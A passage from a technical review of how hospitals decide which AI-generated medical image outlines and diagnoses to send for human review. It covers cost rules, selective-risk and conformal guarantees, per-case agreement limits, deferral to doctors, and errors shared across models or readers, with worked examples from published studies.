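Alternatively, a hospital can set the number of reviews by how much time staff have. If they have time for 250 reviews per 1,000 scans, they review the 250 with the lowest agreement. In the example, this would leave about 22 bad outlines, assuming one in 12 of the extra reviews finds one. The workload is predictable and the signal only has to rank scans correctly, but the number of remaining errors can grow unnoticed. If a new scanner doubled the number of bad outlines, staff would still do 250 reviews and many more bad outlines would get through.

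A cost rule weighs each review against the harm it might prevent. The hospital flags a scan when

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that the outline is bad, r is the share of bad outlines that reviewers correct, H is the harm of an uncorrected one and C is the cost of a review, in the same units as H. Suppose a review takes 5 minutes, reviewers correct 80% of the bad outlines they see, and the hospital considers one uncorrected bad outline as costly as 60 minutes of staff time. A review is then worthwhile if p is more than 5 / (0.8 × 60), or 10.4%.

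In the example, 44% of the scans flagged by the looser cut-off have bad outlines, so reviewing them is clearly worthwhile. The stricter cut-off flags 240 more scans, but only 8.3% of those have bad outlines. On average these extra scans are not worth reviewing, although the riskiest might be. If the harm from a bad outline were more than 75 minutes, the extra scans would be worth reviewing on average. If a bad outline could misdirect radiotherapy, the hospital might put the harm at 10 hours or more, and then even the last 600 scans would be worth reviewing on average.

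To apply the rule, the hospital needs to estimate the chance of a bad outline at each level of model agreement, which it can do using local scans with reference masks. In the earlier invented test of 100 scans, 4% of outlines were bad when model agreement was 0.95 or higher, and 33% were bad when it was between 0.90 and 0.95. If a scan is flagged only when the chance of a bad outline is at least 10.4%, the agreement cut-off would be about 0.95, even though the human value was 0.85.

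Reader disagreement can define which outlines are bad, but it does not determine how many reviews are worth doing. Suppose two hospitals use the same model and their readers agree equally well, but one uses the outlines to study average tumour growth and the other uses them to plan radiotherapy. They could reasonably share a quality limit, but the second hospital should review many more scans because errors in its outlines do more harm.

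The cost rule requires putting a number on the harm, which Geifman and El-Yaniv point out is often hard to do meaningfully. They prefer to choose a tolerable error rate instead, but that choice still implies a number. A hospital that insists on the stricter cut-off in the example is assuming that avoiding a bad outline is worth at least 75 minutes of staff time, and it can ask its clinicians whether that seems right.

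### How much a small test can prove

An error rate measured on a few scans can be far from the true one. At the Mayo Clinic, with the median as the cutoff, 42 of the 50 scans in each test set were accepted. Even if none of those 42 outlines had been bad, the true rate could have been about 7%. If the true rate is b, the chance of no bad outlines among 42 is (1 − b)⁴², which falls to 5% when b reaches 6.9%.

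This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of accepted scans. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a hospital needs 59 accepted scans with no bad ones. It needs 149 for a rate below 2% and 299 for below 1%.

These figures apply only if the hospital chose the cut-off beforehand, rather than trying many on the same scans and keeping the best.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

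Geifman and El-Yaniv's method makes allowance for a search over many cut-offs. The hospital chooses a target for selective risk, such as 5%, and a tolerated chance of missing the target, also 5% here. It then takes m scans with known results and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the scans by the signal and start with a cut-off in the middle.
2. Count the accepted scans and the bad ones among them.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that is still compatible with that count. For k bad results among a accepted, this is the rate b at which the chance of k or fewer bad results equals the tolerated chance divided by the number of cut-offs to be tried.
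4. If b is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which accepts more scans. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Halve the search range each time, for log₂ m steps, rounded up.

The division in step 3 corrects for trying several cut-offs, since each one is another chance of a lucky result. With 50 scans there are six cut-offs, and if none of 42 outlines is bad, the division raises the upper limit on the rate of bad outlines from 7% to 11%.

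The example of 1,000 scans shows the same effect. The looser cut-off let through 840 outlines, of which 30 (3.6%) were bad. If the hospital had fixed this cut-off in advance, the upper limit would be about 4.8%, which meets the 5% target. If the hospital had found it through the ten-step search, the limit would be about 5.6%, which misses the target, so the hospital would have to choose a stricter cut-off and review more scans.

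Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Using about 5,000 labelled images, they set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The classifier then accepted 79% of a separate set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Few hospitals have 5,000 scans with reference masks, so most would have to accept a higher target error rate or a less certain guarantee.

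### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that needs fewer scans but holds only on average. It extends split conformal prediction, the method behind the lower bound on the Dice score described earlier, from a simple hit or miss to other kinds of loss. The hospital takes n calibration scans with reference masks and picks the lowest cut-off t at which

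n/(n + 1) × R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(t) is the average loss on the calibration scans, B is the largest possible loss for one scan and α is the target. For flagging, the loss is 1 if the hospital accepts a bad outline and 0 otherwise, so the condition becomes

(bad outlines accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next scan as bad and accepted. If the next scan comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 scans, so its expected loss is at most their average.

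In the example, the looser cut-off gives 31/1,001, just above 3%. A hospital with a target of 3% would have to raise the cut-off until it accepted no more than 29 bad outlines. For a target of 1%, it would need at least 99 calibration scans even if it accepted no bad outlines.

The target here applies to generalized risk. It cannot apply directly to selective risk, because the method requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. To restore the guarantee, they replace the loss at each cut-off with the highest loss at that cut-off or any stricter one, but this can lead to many unnecessary reviews. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder correction that adjusts the average loss instead of each scan's loss. The milder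 correction's guarantee holds only as the number of calibration scans grows very large.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over both the new scan and the choice of calibration scans. If many hospitals each calibrated on their own sample, their average risk would meet the target, but some of them would exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this when they used the method to enlarge a model's masks of bowel polyps until the masks missed no more than 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the masks missed 9.9% on average with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

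Like the earlier lower bound, the guarantee assumes that the calibration scans and future scans are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell from the data which came first. The formula does not show when a new scanner or patient group breaks this assumption.

### Errors far from the outline

A guarantee for all errors together can hide poor results for the most important ones. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) reports this problem in a system that uses conformal risk control to choose which parts of an image a reviewer should check. The system leaves the model's mask unchanged and highlights the pixels most likely to be wrong, rather than flagging whole scans.

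The researchers tested the system on 2,594 photographs of skin lesions and 780 breast ultrasound images. A second network estimated the chance that each pixel of a mask was wrong. To give this network realistic examples of errors, the researchers trained five segmentation models, each on four-fifths of the development images, and collected their errors on the remaining fifth. The final system highlights every pixel whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 20% of the wrong pixels in an image would be outside the highlighted area.

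A 20% target for remaining errors doesn't account for where those errors are. Suppose a mask has 100 wrong pixels, of which 80 lie along its edge and 20 belong to a second lesion that the model missed. A system that highlights only the 80 edge pixels meets the target exactly, but the reviewer never sees the missed lesion. Small errors along the edge are also often the least important, because readers differ from each other in the same way.

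Paul and colleagues therefore compared a single pooled threshold with two separate ones, each with its own 20% target. The first applied within five pixels of the model's outline and the second to the rest of the image. If the model had marked nothing, the second applied to the whole image. They set each threshold using only calibration images with errors in its region, since images without any would have made the average look better.

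| | Skin, pooled | Skin, separate | Breast, pooled | Breast, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors missed | 18.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Errors near the outline missed | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors far from the outline missed | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the image highlighted | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

The pooled threshold met its overall target but missed about a third of the errors far from the outline. Separate thresholds brought this down to about a fifth. They also increased the share of missed lesion areas that the system at least partly highlighted, from 72% to 82% on skin and from 61% to 76% on breast images. (This leaves out areas smaller than 25 pixels.)

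The reviewer has to look at more of the image in return. The average increase was modest, but in the worst 5% of breast images the system highlighted at least 38.5% of the image. The larger area doesn't explain the improvement. When Paul and colleagues highlighted the same number of pixels in each image but chose the ones with the highest estimated risk, they still missed 28% of the far errors on skin images and 26% on breast images.

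The 20.9% for breast images is slightly above the target, which is possible because the guarantee concerns an average. Only 49 of the calibration images had errors far from the outline. When the researchers reshuffled the calibration and test images 500 times, the share of far errors missed averaged 19.4% for skin images and 19.3% for breast images, but it was above 20% in just over 40% of the splits. Without the added 1 in the formula, the average for breast images rose to 21.4%, so the correction matters when calibration images are scarce.

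This kind of guarantee can hold even with a poor signal, but the system then has to highlight more of the image. With a much simpler network for estimating risk, the system still met both targets on skin images but highlighted 17.8% of the picture instead of 11.4%. A stricter target also increases the highlighted area. Halving the target from 20% to 10% raised it to 18.9% on skin images and 30.9% on breast images. Paul and colleagues call 20% a research setting and say the target should depend on how serious a missed error would be, as in the cost rule above.

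On another collection of 200 skin images, the system with its original settings missed 21.4% of the errors near the outline and 26.2% of those far from it, both above the target. The researchers then reset only the two thresholds, using 100 of the new images, and tested on the other 100. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rates fell to 19.1% and 19.3%, while the highlighted area grew from 13.9% to 16.2%. The miss rate for far errors still exceeded the target in 41% of the splits, compared with 94% under the original settings.

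A hundred local images may not be enough elsewhere, because enough of them must contain the relevant errors. In this collection, a typical set of 100 had 59 images with errors far from the outline. A hospital whose model rarely makes such errors would have to outline many more images to collect as many examples. The study did not test whether the highlighting helped reviewers work faster or correct more errors.

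### Sending thyroid images to a radiologist

The same trade-off applies to diagnoses. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five models to estimate the chance that a thyroid nodule is cancer. Their system suggests a needle biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or sends the image to a radiologist.

An image goes to the radiologist if the models disagree too much. The researchers set the limit on disagreement so that about 80% of images would pass. Images that pass still go to the radiologist if the average estimated chance of cancer is neither low nor high. The researchers chose the cutoffs so that at least 98% of nodules with a suggestion of no biopsy would be benign, and at least 95% of those with a suggestion of biopsy would be cancer. They set a stricter requirement for suggesting no biopsy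 because they judged a missed cancer to be worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

The system suggested a biopsy for 60.0% of 5,000 images, suggested no biopsy for 8.9%, and sent 31.1% to review. It suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 images of cancer. Those 14 are 0.4% of the cancers and 0.3% of all images, but 3.2% of the 443 images that received that suggestion. The 3.2% matters most to a patient who receives it, and is worse than the researchers' target of 2%.

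One reason is that they set the thresholds on only 400 images at a time. They repeated the procedure five times on different parts of the data. The system suggested no biopsy when the estimated chance of cancer was below a threshold, and that threshold ranged from 1% to 38% across the five runs. The review rate ranged from 23% to 39%. A hospital that had run the procedure only once would not have known how much its workload depended on chance.

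The distance of the average prediction from certainty was a better signal than disagreement between the models. Sadib and colleagues measured disagreement with mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. It is high when some models give a high probability of cancer and others a low one, but zero when all five put the chance at 50%. The area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.045 for mutual information and 0.031 for the simpler signal. With the simpler signal, the review rate was similar at 32.3%, and only 0.14% of the cancers got a suggestion of no biopsy.

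The researchers then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another collection. With the settings that had produced a 31% review rate, 63% of these images went to review. With stricter settings chosen in advance for this test, the rate was 83.7%. Even so, only 77% of the nodules with a suggested biopsy were cancer, well short of the 95% target, so the extra reviews had not maintained the quality of the accepted results.

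The system suggested no biopsy for only six of the 614 images. All six nodules were benign, but with so few cases the true error rate for these suggestions could be as high as 39%. Cancer is also far more common in the collections than in most clinics. If 5% of nodules were cancer and the system otherwise performed as it did on the first collection, 29% of the biopsies it suggested would find cancer.

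### Checking 45,519 heart scans

Large research projects can review only a very small share of their scans. Bard, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Quality-Controlled Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Pericardial Fat Quantification*, outlined the fat around the heart on scans from UK Biobank. They predicted each scan's Dice score from the agreement between 15 Monte Carlo dropout masks. On 87 test scans, the predicted and true scores had a correlation of 0.75.

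Following earlier studies, the researchers counted a predicted score below 0.60 as poor, 0.60 to 0.80 as medium and above 0.80 as good. Of 45,519 scans, 94.3% were medium or good. The team excluded the 2,591 poor scans and used the rest to study the link between heart fat and diabetes.

The team also had three readers outline 50 scans, and the average Dice scores for the three pairs of readers were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.81. The model's average score against one of the readers was 0.80, so it agreed with that reader about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But its average predicted score over all the scans was 0.77. If the team had used the average human value of about 0.80 as the cut-off, it might have flagged half of the scans. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 760 hours, compared with 86 hours for the 2,591 scans below 0.60. In many of the extra reviews, the model's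 outline would differ from a reader's no more than another reader's would.

Excluding poor scans takes less work than correcting them, and it is acceptable in a study of averages as long as the people excluded do not differ much from the rest. A hospital cannot exclude scans this way, because each patient needs a result.

The 94.3% is also a prediction, since nobody outlined most of these scans by hand. To estimate the errors that remain, a reader could outline a random sample of the accepted scans. If none of the AI's outlines in a sample of 299 were poor, the team could be 95% confident that the rate of poor outlines was below 1%. That would still allow up to about 430 poor outlines among the 42,928 accepted scans.

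## Setting a separate limit for each case

So far, every scan has had the same quality limit, which is too lax for easy scans and too strict for hard ones. Raising the limit helps with easy scans but makes it even stricter for hard ones, so no single value suits both.

Fournel and colleagues, who studied COVID-19 lung lesions, propose a separate limit for each image. Their software predicts how well radiologists would agree on a new CT slice and uses that prediction as the quality limit for that slice.

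### What makes a lesion hard to outline

The researchers measured agreement on each slice by averaging three Dice scores against the reference radiologist's outline. Two scores came from the other radiologists and one from the reference radiologist's second attempt. People usually agree more with themselves than with others, so including the second attempt probably makes the limits a little stricter.

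The researchers then looked for image features that correlated with agreement. Texture had the strongest correlation (−0.57). Radiologists agreed least on fragmented lesions, where the brightness changes every few pixels. The next strongest was a measure of shape, the length of the lesion's edge relative to its area (−0.56). Radiologists agreed more on larger lesions (0.49), while the lesion's position in the lung correlated only weakly with agreement (0.16).

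Part of the effect of shape may be an effect of size. For a circle, the perimeter divided by the area is 2/r, so a small round lesion counts as more complex than a large one. Small structures also get lower Dice scores even when readers are equally precise. A separate limit for each image would correct for this, unlike a fixed Dice limit. Size probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because a different measure of shape irregularity had the same correlation of −0.56.

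### Predicting agreement on a new slice

A new slice has no human outline, so the software must use the model's outline. Fournel and colleagues trained two networks on 144 other CT scans, averaged their outputs to get the outline, and used the differences between them to make an uncertainty map. They then used two predictors. One used measurements of the outlined region and the map, and the other was a neural network that received the slice, the outline and the map directly. They averaged the two predictions to get the final one.

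This prediction differed from the radiologists' actual agreement by 5.6 points on average (0.056 on the Dice scale), compared with 10.0 points for a single limit set at the average of 0.68. Removing the uncertainty map increased the first predictor's error only slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4 points.

If the limit is based on the model's own outline, errors in that outline could help it pass. For example, if the model breaks a smooth lesion into ragged pieces, the software may measure a complex shape, predict poor agreement between readers and lower the limit. The uncertainty map could have a similar effect, because disagreement between the networks may lower both the estimated quality of the outline and the limit it has to meet.

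### A test with simulated scores

To see how many decisions the new limits would improve, Fournel and colleagues drew a random Dice score for each slice from a normal distribution with the same mean (0.68) and standard deviation (0.13) as the radiologists' agreement. They counted a score as good if it was above the radiologists' actual agreement on that slice.

| | Single limit of 0.68 | Predicted limit |
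|---|---|---|
| Good slices accepted | 2,846 of 3,734 (76.2%) | 3,274 of 3,734 (87.7%) |
| Bad slices rejected | 2,958 of 4,006 (73.8%) | 3,500 of 4,006 (87.3%) |
| Bad slices accepted | 1,048 | 506 |
| Good slices rejected | 888 | 460 |
| All slices rejected | 3,846 | 3,960 |

The predicted limits roughly halved both kinds of mistake, while the number of rejected slices rose by only 3%. If a person reviewed every rejected slice, the workload would be almost the same, but more of the outlines they reviewed would be bad.

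However, these results depend very little on the images. If scores and actual agreement follow the same bell curve and are unrelated, both are above average in a quarter of slices, and the score is the lower of the two in half of those. A single limit at the average would accept these bad slices, which make up one in eight of the total. Since half of all slices would be bad, it would accept 25% of the bad ones, close to the 26.2% in the test. With a typical prediction error of the size Fournel and colleagues found, the same reasoning gives about 13% for the predicted limits, compared with 12.7% in the test. The simulation therefore adds little to the finding that the prediction error fell from 10.0 to 5.6 points.

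Real scores would also depend on the image, since models often do worse on slices that readers find hard. Suppose a model always scores 0.05 below the radiologists' agreement, so every outline is slightly bad. If agreement and prediction errors follow bell curves, the single limit would accept about 35% of these outlines and the predicted limits about 25%. The predicted limits would still be better but would no longer halve the mistakes.

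The test also used each outline's true Dice score, whereas in a hospital the software would have only an estimate, with its own error. The test counted an outline as "good" if its score was better than the radiologists' agreement, so a perfect prediction of that agreement would have scored 100%, whether or not the accepted outlines were safe to use.

In a published review of the work by Fournel and colleagues, a peer reviewer pointed out that AI may not struggle where people do, and mentioned anecdotal evidence that AI often misses large lung nodules but finds small ones. The researchers replied that they predict reader agreement only to decide what score an automatic outline should reach. That answers the objection for the limit, but a hospital still needs a separate signal for the model's own errors. Other reviewers noted that the study covers a single disease and does not compare the method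 with other kinds of quality control. The slices also seem to come from only 30 patients, since part of the analysis ran 30 rounds and left out a different patient each time.

### Should the bar be lower for hard cases?

A separate limit for each case is a fairer test of the model, because the model never has to do better than human readers do on that case. But the limit is lowest for the cases where readers disagree most, and the patients in those cases may be the ones who would benefit most from a second opinion.

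Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give an argument for leniency. They propose that a mistake should cost less when people disagree about the right answer. If a people vote yes and b vote no, the cost of a wrong answer is the size of

log((a + 1) / (b + 1))

For a vote of ten to none, the weight is log 11 = 2.40. For six to four it is log(7/5) = 0.34, so a mistake on the unanimous case counts about seven times as much. Weighting errors this way for a model that detects toxic online comments changed its error rate of 5.3% to a weighted error rate of 1.8%, on a scale where random guessing gives 50%. Most of the model's mistakes were on comments that people also disagreed about.

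This makes sense for toxic comments, where there may be no right answer beyond what people think. It is less convincing for a diagnosis. If six of ten radiologists suspect cancer and the patient has it, missing the cancer does as much harm as if all ten had suspected it. Kang and Mussmann mention medical screening as a use for their approach, but they did not test it on scans read by several doctors. Their one medical dataset concerns high blood pressure, and they weight errors in it according to how far the reading is from the threshold of 130.

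Disagreement may also come from the readers rather than the image. In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) assume that each structure has one true outline and that every reader draws an imperfect version of it. They train one network to estimate the true outline and another to learn each reader's habits, such as drawing outlines that are too large. If their assumption holds for a particular scan, low agreement is a reason to correct the readers' outlines before using them, and lowering the limit would mean accepting worse outlines from the model because the readers made mistakes. Fournel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for skill, fatigue or how closely the radiologists followed the protocol.

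### Sending likely disagreements to a second doctor

The opposite policy is to predict which cases doctors will disagree about and send those to more people. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) tried to predict disagreement from photographs of the back of the eye in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*. Doctors grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and patients with a grade of 3 or more need to see a specialist. Doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist for more than 20% of the images.

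The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ:

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

where p₁ is the share of doctors who chose grade 1, and so on. If six of ten doctors choose grade 1 and four choose grade 2, the disagreement is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.

A model can learn to predict the disagreement scores directly, or it can predict the share of doctors choosing each grade, from which the formula gives the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues prove that the second method overestimates disagreement when doctors know things that the image does not show. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor gives the first patient a 2 and the second a 3. The actual disagreement is zero for both, and a model trained directly on the disagreement scores would learn this. A model that predicts the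 grades from the photograph alone can predict only an even split, which gives a disagreement of 0.5.

In practice, the direct method predicted disagreement somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.766 for the best version of the two-step method.

A more important test was whether predicted disagreement also predicts wrong diagnoses. For a smaller set of images, three doctors graded each image separately, then discussed it until they agreed on a final grade. Many other doctors graded the same images individually. The direct method predicted where the majority of the other doctors would differ from the final grade, with an AUC of 0.810. The AUC was 0.862 for the decision to refer a patient.

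At least for these photographs, careful discussion is more likely to overturn the usual answer when doctors disagree. This is evidence against treating all disagreement as harmless. One photograph in the paper drew a wide spread of grades, but the doctors who discussed it settled on grade 1, meaning no disease.

### Dividing doctors' time between cases

Sending a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor is likely to do better than the model. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, therefore consider both kinds of error. Their aim is to minimise

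errors of the model on the cases it handles + errors of doctors on the rest

with a fixed total number of readings by doctors. Every case left to the model frees a reading for another. If a clinic has 100 photographs and time for 100 readings, leaving 40 photographs to the model allows an average of 1.7 readings for each of the other 60.

The researchers trained one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the model's. They ranked the photographs by the doctors' predicted error minus the model's, and left those with the highest values to the model. Suppose doctors would misjudge one photograph 30% of the time and the model 10%, while doctors would misjudge another 2% of the time and the model 5%. The model should handle the first photograph, even though doctors disagree about it far more. So high predicted disagreement alone is not enough reason to send a case to a single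 doctor.

Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the model alone about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced it to about 3.5%. The researchers chose that division using the same photographs they used to measure the errors, so a clinic should expect a somewhat smaller gain. The model made no errors on the 44% of photographs that ranked highest for automation, but the researchers could find that cutoff only because they knew the right answers, and a clinic would have to set it in advance.

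### Chest X-rays and parts of images

Predicting disagreement is harder when an image can show many problems. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees, with at least two readers per image. They trained a model to predict how often readers would disagree about each finding, and suggest that X-rays with high predicted disagreement could go to a more experienced reader.

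On 300 test images, the model's average predicted disagreement rate (36.0%) was close to the actual rate (31.8%), but this does not show that it can identify the difficult cases. The model predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) about whether an X-ray was free of findings, which readers disagreed about least (26.4%). Across the nine categories, predicted and actual rates had a weak negative correlation of about −0.3. A hospital that relied on these predictions might send many clear, normal X-rays to its most experienced readers.

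Sharma and colleagues also trained the model to predict disagreement between readers and AI models. They consider such disagreement a reason not to rely on the AI's answer. It can differ a lot from disagreement among readers. On a separate set of X-rays, AI models and readers disagreed 44.1% of the time about whether an image was free of findings.

When the AI result is an outline, a hospital can send only the difficult part of the image to a person. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide for each pixel whether to keep its own answer or use an expert's. On five tasks with real clinicians' outlines and one expert per task, the model handed over 1.3% to 3.2% of the pixels, and the Dice score rose by 0.004 to 0.038. The gains were often much larger with artificial expert masks. For liver tumours, for example, these masks raised the score from 0.59 to 0.91.

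These percentages may understate the work. If a tumour covers 1% of an image, handing over 0.5% of the pixels could mean redrawing half of the tumour. The clinicians had also outlined the structures beforehand, so the study does not measure how long they would take to correct scattered patches.

Adapting the amount of review to each image also differs from reviewing the same share of every image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a rule that sends a fixed percentage of each image's pixels to review, starting with the most uncertain. According to the paper, this wastes effort on easy images and may not cover enough of the hard ones.

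### One easy and one hard patient

Fournel and colleagues' two example patients show how the policies differ. Suppose a model's outline has a Dice score of 0.75 for the easy patient and 0.63 for the hard one, and the software estimates both scores correctly.

| | Easy patient | Hard patient |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' actual agreement | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Predicted agreement | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Model's outline (invented) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
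| Single limit of 0.68 | Accept | Review |
| Predicted agreement as the limit | Review | Accept |
| Review if predicted agreement is below 0.68 | Accept | Review |

Here the single limit and the second-opinion policy lead to the same decisions, but for different reasons. If the model's outline for the hard patient had scored 0.75, it would have passed the single limit but still gone to a person under the second-opinion policy.

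If one radiologist redraws the easy patient's lesion, the score should rise from 0.75 to about 0.85. If one radiologist redraws the hard patient's lesion, the score would probably fall from the model's 0.63 to about 0.56. The predicted limit therefore makes better use of a reviewer's time when only one is available. Under the earlier cost rule, each review of a hard scan is worth less because a single reviewer corrects a smaller share of the bad outlines.

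But accepting the hard patient's outline does not make it reliable. An outline with a Dice score of 0.63 that lies entirely inside the reference outline covers only 46% of the lesion. That may be enough to tell mild disease from severe, but not to measure whether the lesion has grown by a fifth since the last scan. If treatment depends on the measurement, the hospital needs several readers for this patient, even though the model did as well as any one of them.

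When several readers review a case, they also need a way to settle disagreements. For skin biopsies, *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* considers a rule in which a third doctor reads the sample if the first two disagree. The final diagnosis is the one that at least two doctors chose, or the middle one if all three differ. For outlines, the hospital could include each pixel that at least two of three readers marked, or ask the readers to discuss the scan as the eye doctors did. If they still cannot agree, the clinician should see the range of their measurements instead of a single number.

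## Wrong results that pass the threshold

Several readers can settle a difficult case only if the software flags it. A bad outline that the software accepts goes to the surgeon unchecked. Some bad outlines get through because the agreement signal is imprecise, but others have causes that a hospital can look for.

### Models that make the same mistake

Suppose a patient has a 60 mL tumour in one kidney and a 40 mL tumour in the other, and the training scans rarely showed tumours on both sides. All five models outline the first tumour and miss the second. Their masks might agree with one another at 0.97, so a cut-off of 0.90 would not flag the scan, even though the true Dice score is at most 2 × 60 / (60 + 100) = 0.75.

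The risk depends on how independent the models are. If each model misses 10% of second tumours and their errors are unrelated, all five miss the same tumour once in 100,000 cases. If they have all learned to miss the same tumours, it happens once in ten. Models that differ only in their random starting points are probably closer to the second case. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, combining three such models instead of using one reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.059 for the whole tumour on 271 brain scans.

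Shared training data can affect models from different developers too. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six public models on 18 chest CT scans from four patients. Four made errors in the ribs and vertebrae, such as merging several vertebrae under one label. All four had been trained on the same public dataset, TotalSegmentator, and the researchers suspect that its labels caused the errors. The other two had been trained on corrected or different labels, and agreed well on every vertebra.

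The researchers found these errors by inspecting the structures on which the six models agreed poorly. A majority vote could still have favoured the wrong answer, since the error-prone models outnumbered the others two to one. If all six had made the same error, they would have appeared to agree perfectly.

Agreement can depend on which models a hospital uses. For the breastbone, two of the models agreed with each other at more than 0.95, and so did another two, but the first pair drew the lower tip long and straight while the second drew it short and rounded. A hospital that used only one of these pairs would not have known that the tip was in doubt.

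Models can also produce matching outlines of a structure but label it incorrectly. Hémon and colleagues show a chest scan on which both of their networks outlined the ribs and vertebrae but numbered them one level off. Each vertebra's outline then has a Dice score near zero, even though it follows the edge of the neighboring vertebra.

One remedy is to combine models with different designs and training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) did this for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two of the five tools were neural networks, and the other three matched the new scan to scans with known outlines. The tools were also trained on different mixes of healthy people and patients with dementia, epilepsy or autism. On 59 patients with manual outlines, a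 combination of three tools was as accurate as all five, and disagreement between the three helped to identify gross failures.

Different tools may also disagree when none of them is wrong. In the study by Giebeler and colleagues, one model defined the heart more narrowly than three others. The four models' Dice scores against the region they all shared were 0.75 to 0.90, but the other three scored above 0.95 when that model was left out. A hospital should check that its tools define each structure the same way, or it will review many good outlines.

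Simple rules about anatomy can catch some errors that every model makes. In one kidney scan from the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, the models agreed on a wrong region, marking an extra kidney. Software that counts kidneys could have flagged the error.

The dental study by Mim tested such rules against a baseline that used a single model's confidence, not agreement between models. With a quality limit of 0.70, the baseline had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing. Its AUC ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 as the limit rose from 0.60 to 0.80. One reason for the low AUC is that easy background pixels dominate the average confidence, so one almost empty mask had a confidence of 99.96%.

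Mim then raised the AUC to 0.84 by combining confidence with the sharpness of the mask's edge, the number of separate pieces and whether the area was plausible. Part of the gain may come from nearly empty masks, which a check of the area alone would find. Mim deliberately chose a mediocre model, with an average Dice score of 0.70, so the rules might find fewer errors in a better one. The rules would not catch a wrong outline with a plausible size and shape.

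### Readers who make the same mistake

Readers can also agree on a wrong outline, because they all look at the same image, which may not show the whole tumour. To check the outline, researchers need evidence from outside the image, such as surgically removed tissue.

*Isotropic Expansion of the Intraprostatic Gross Tumor Volume* (Kramer, Spohn and colleagues, 2020) studied 22 men who had an MR scan before surgery to remove the prostate. A radiologist and a radiation oncologist agreed on an outline of the tumour on each scan. A pathologist then outlined the cancer in slices of the removed prostate, and the researchers aligned these slices with the scan. The median tumour volume was 4.7 mL in the tissue but 2.6 mL on the scan. The experts' outlines covered a median of 39% of the cancer and had a median Dice score of 0.46 against the pathologist's.

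Imperfect alignment probably explains part of the low Dice score, but it cannot explain why the volumes differ so much. Shrinkage of the prostate after surgery cannot explain the difference either, because it would make the tumour look smaller in the tissue, not larger.

Agreement between readers does not reveal this problem. *Integration of prostate-specific membrane antigen-PET and multiparametric MRI*, a review, describes a study of 68 other patients in which readers' outlines of prostate tumours had a median Dice score of 0.67 to 0.69 against each other. If a hospital set its quality threshold at 0.67, a model that copied its readers perfectly would score 1.00 in every test, but it would typically miss more than half of the cancer in patients like those of Kramer and colleagues. Adding more readers would not help if they all missed the same part.

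If readers consistently draw tumours too small, a hospital can widen the outlines. Kramer and colleagues tested this in steps of 1 mm, without going beyond the edge of the prostate:

| Widening | Cancer covered (median) | Dice score against tissue (median) | Share of the prostate inside the outline (median) | Patients whose outline touched the urethra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.46 | 7% | 36% |
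| 1 mm | 62% | 0.51 | 12% | 41% |
| 2 mm | 70% | 0.52 | 16% | 41% |
| 3 mm | 80% | 0.46 | 21% | 64% |
| 4 mm | 87% | 0.44 | 25% | 73% |

They recommend 2 mm, because wider margins include more healthy tissue and often reach the urethra, which radiation can damage. A fixed margin corrects the average error rather than each patient's. In four of the 22 men, no margin improved the Dice score. In another, the best margin raised the score from 0.03 to only 0.22, so the experts had largely marked the wrong place.

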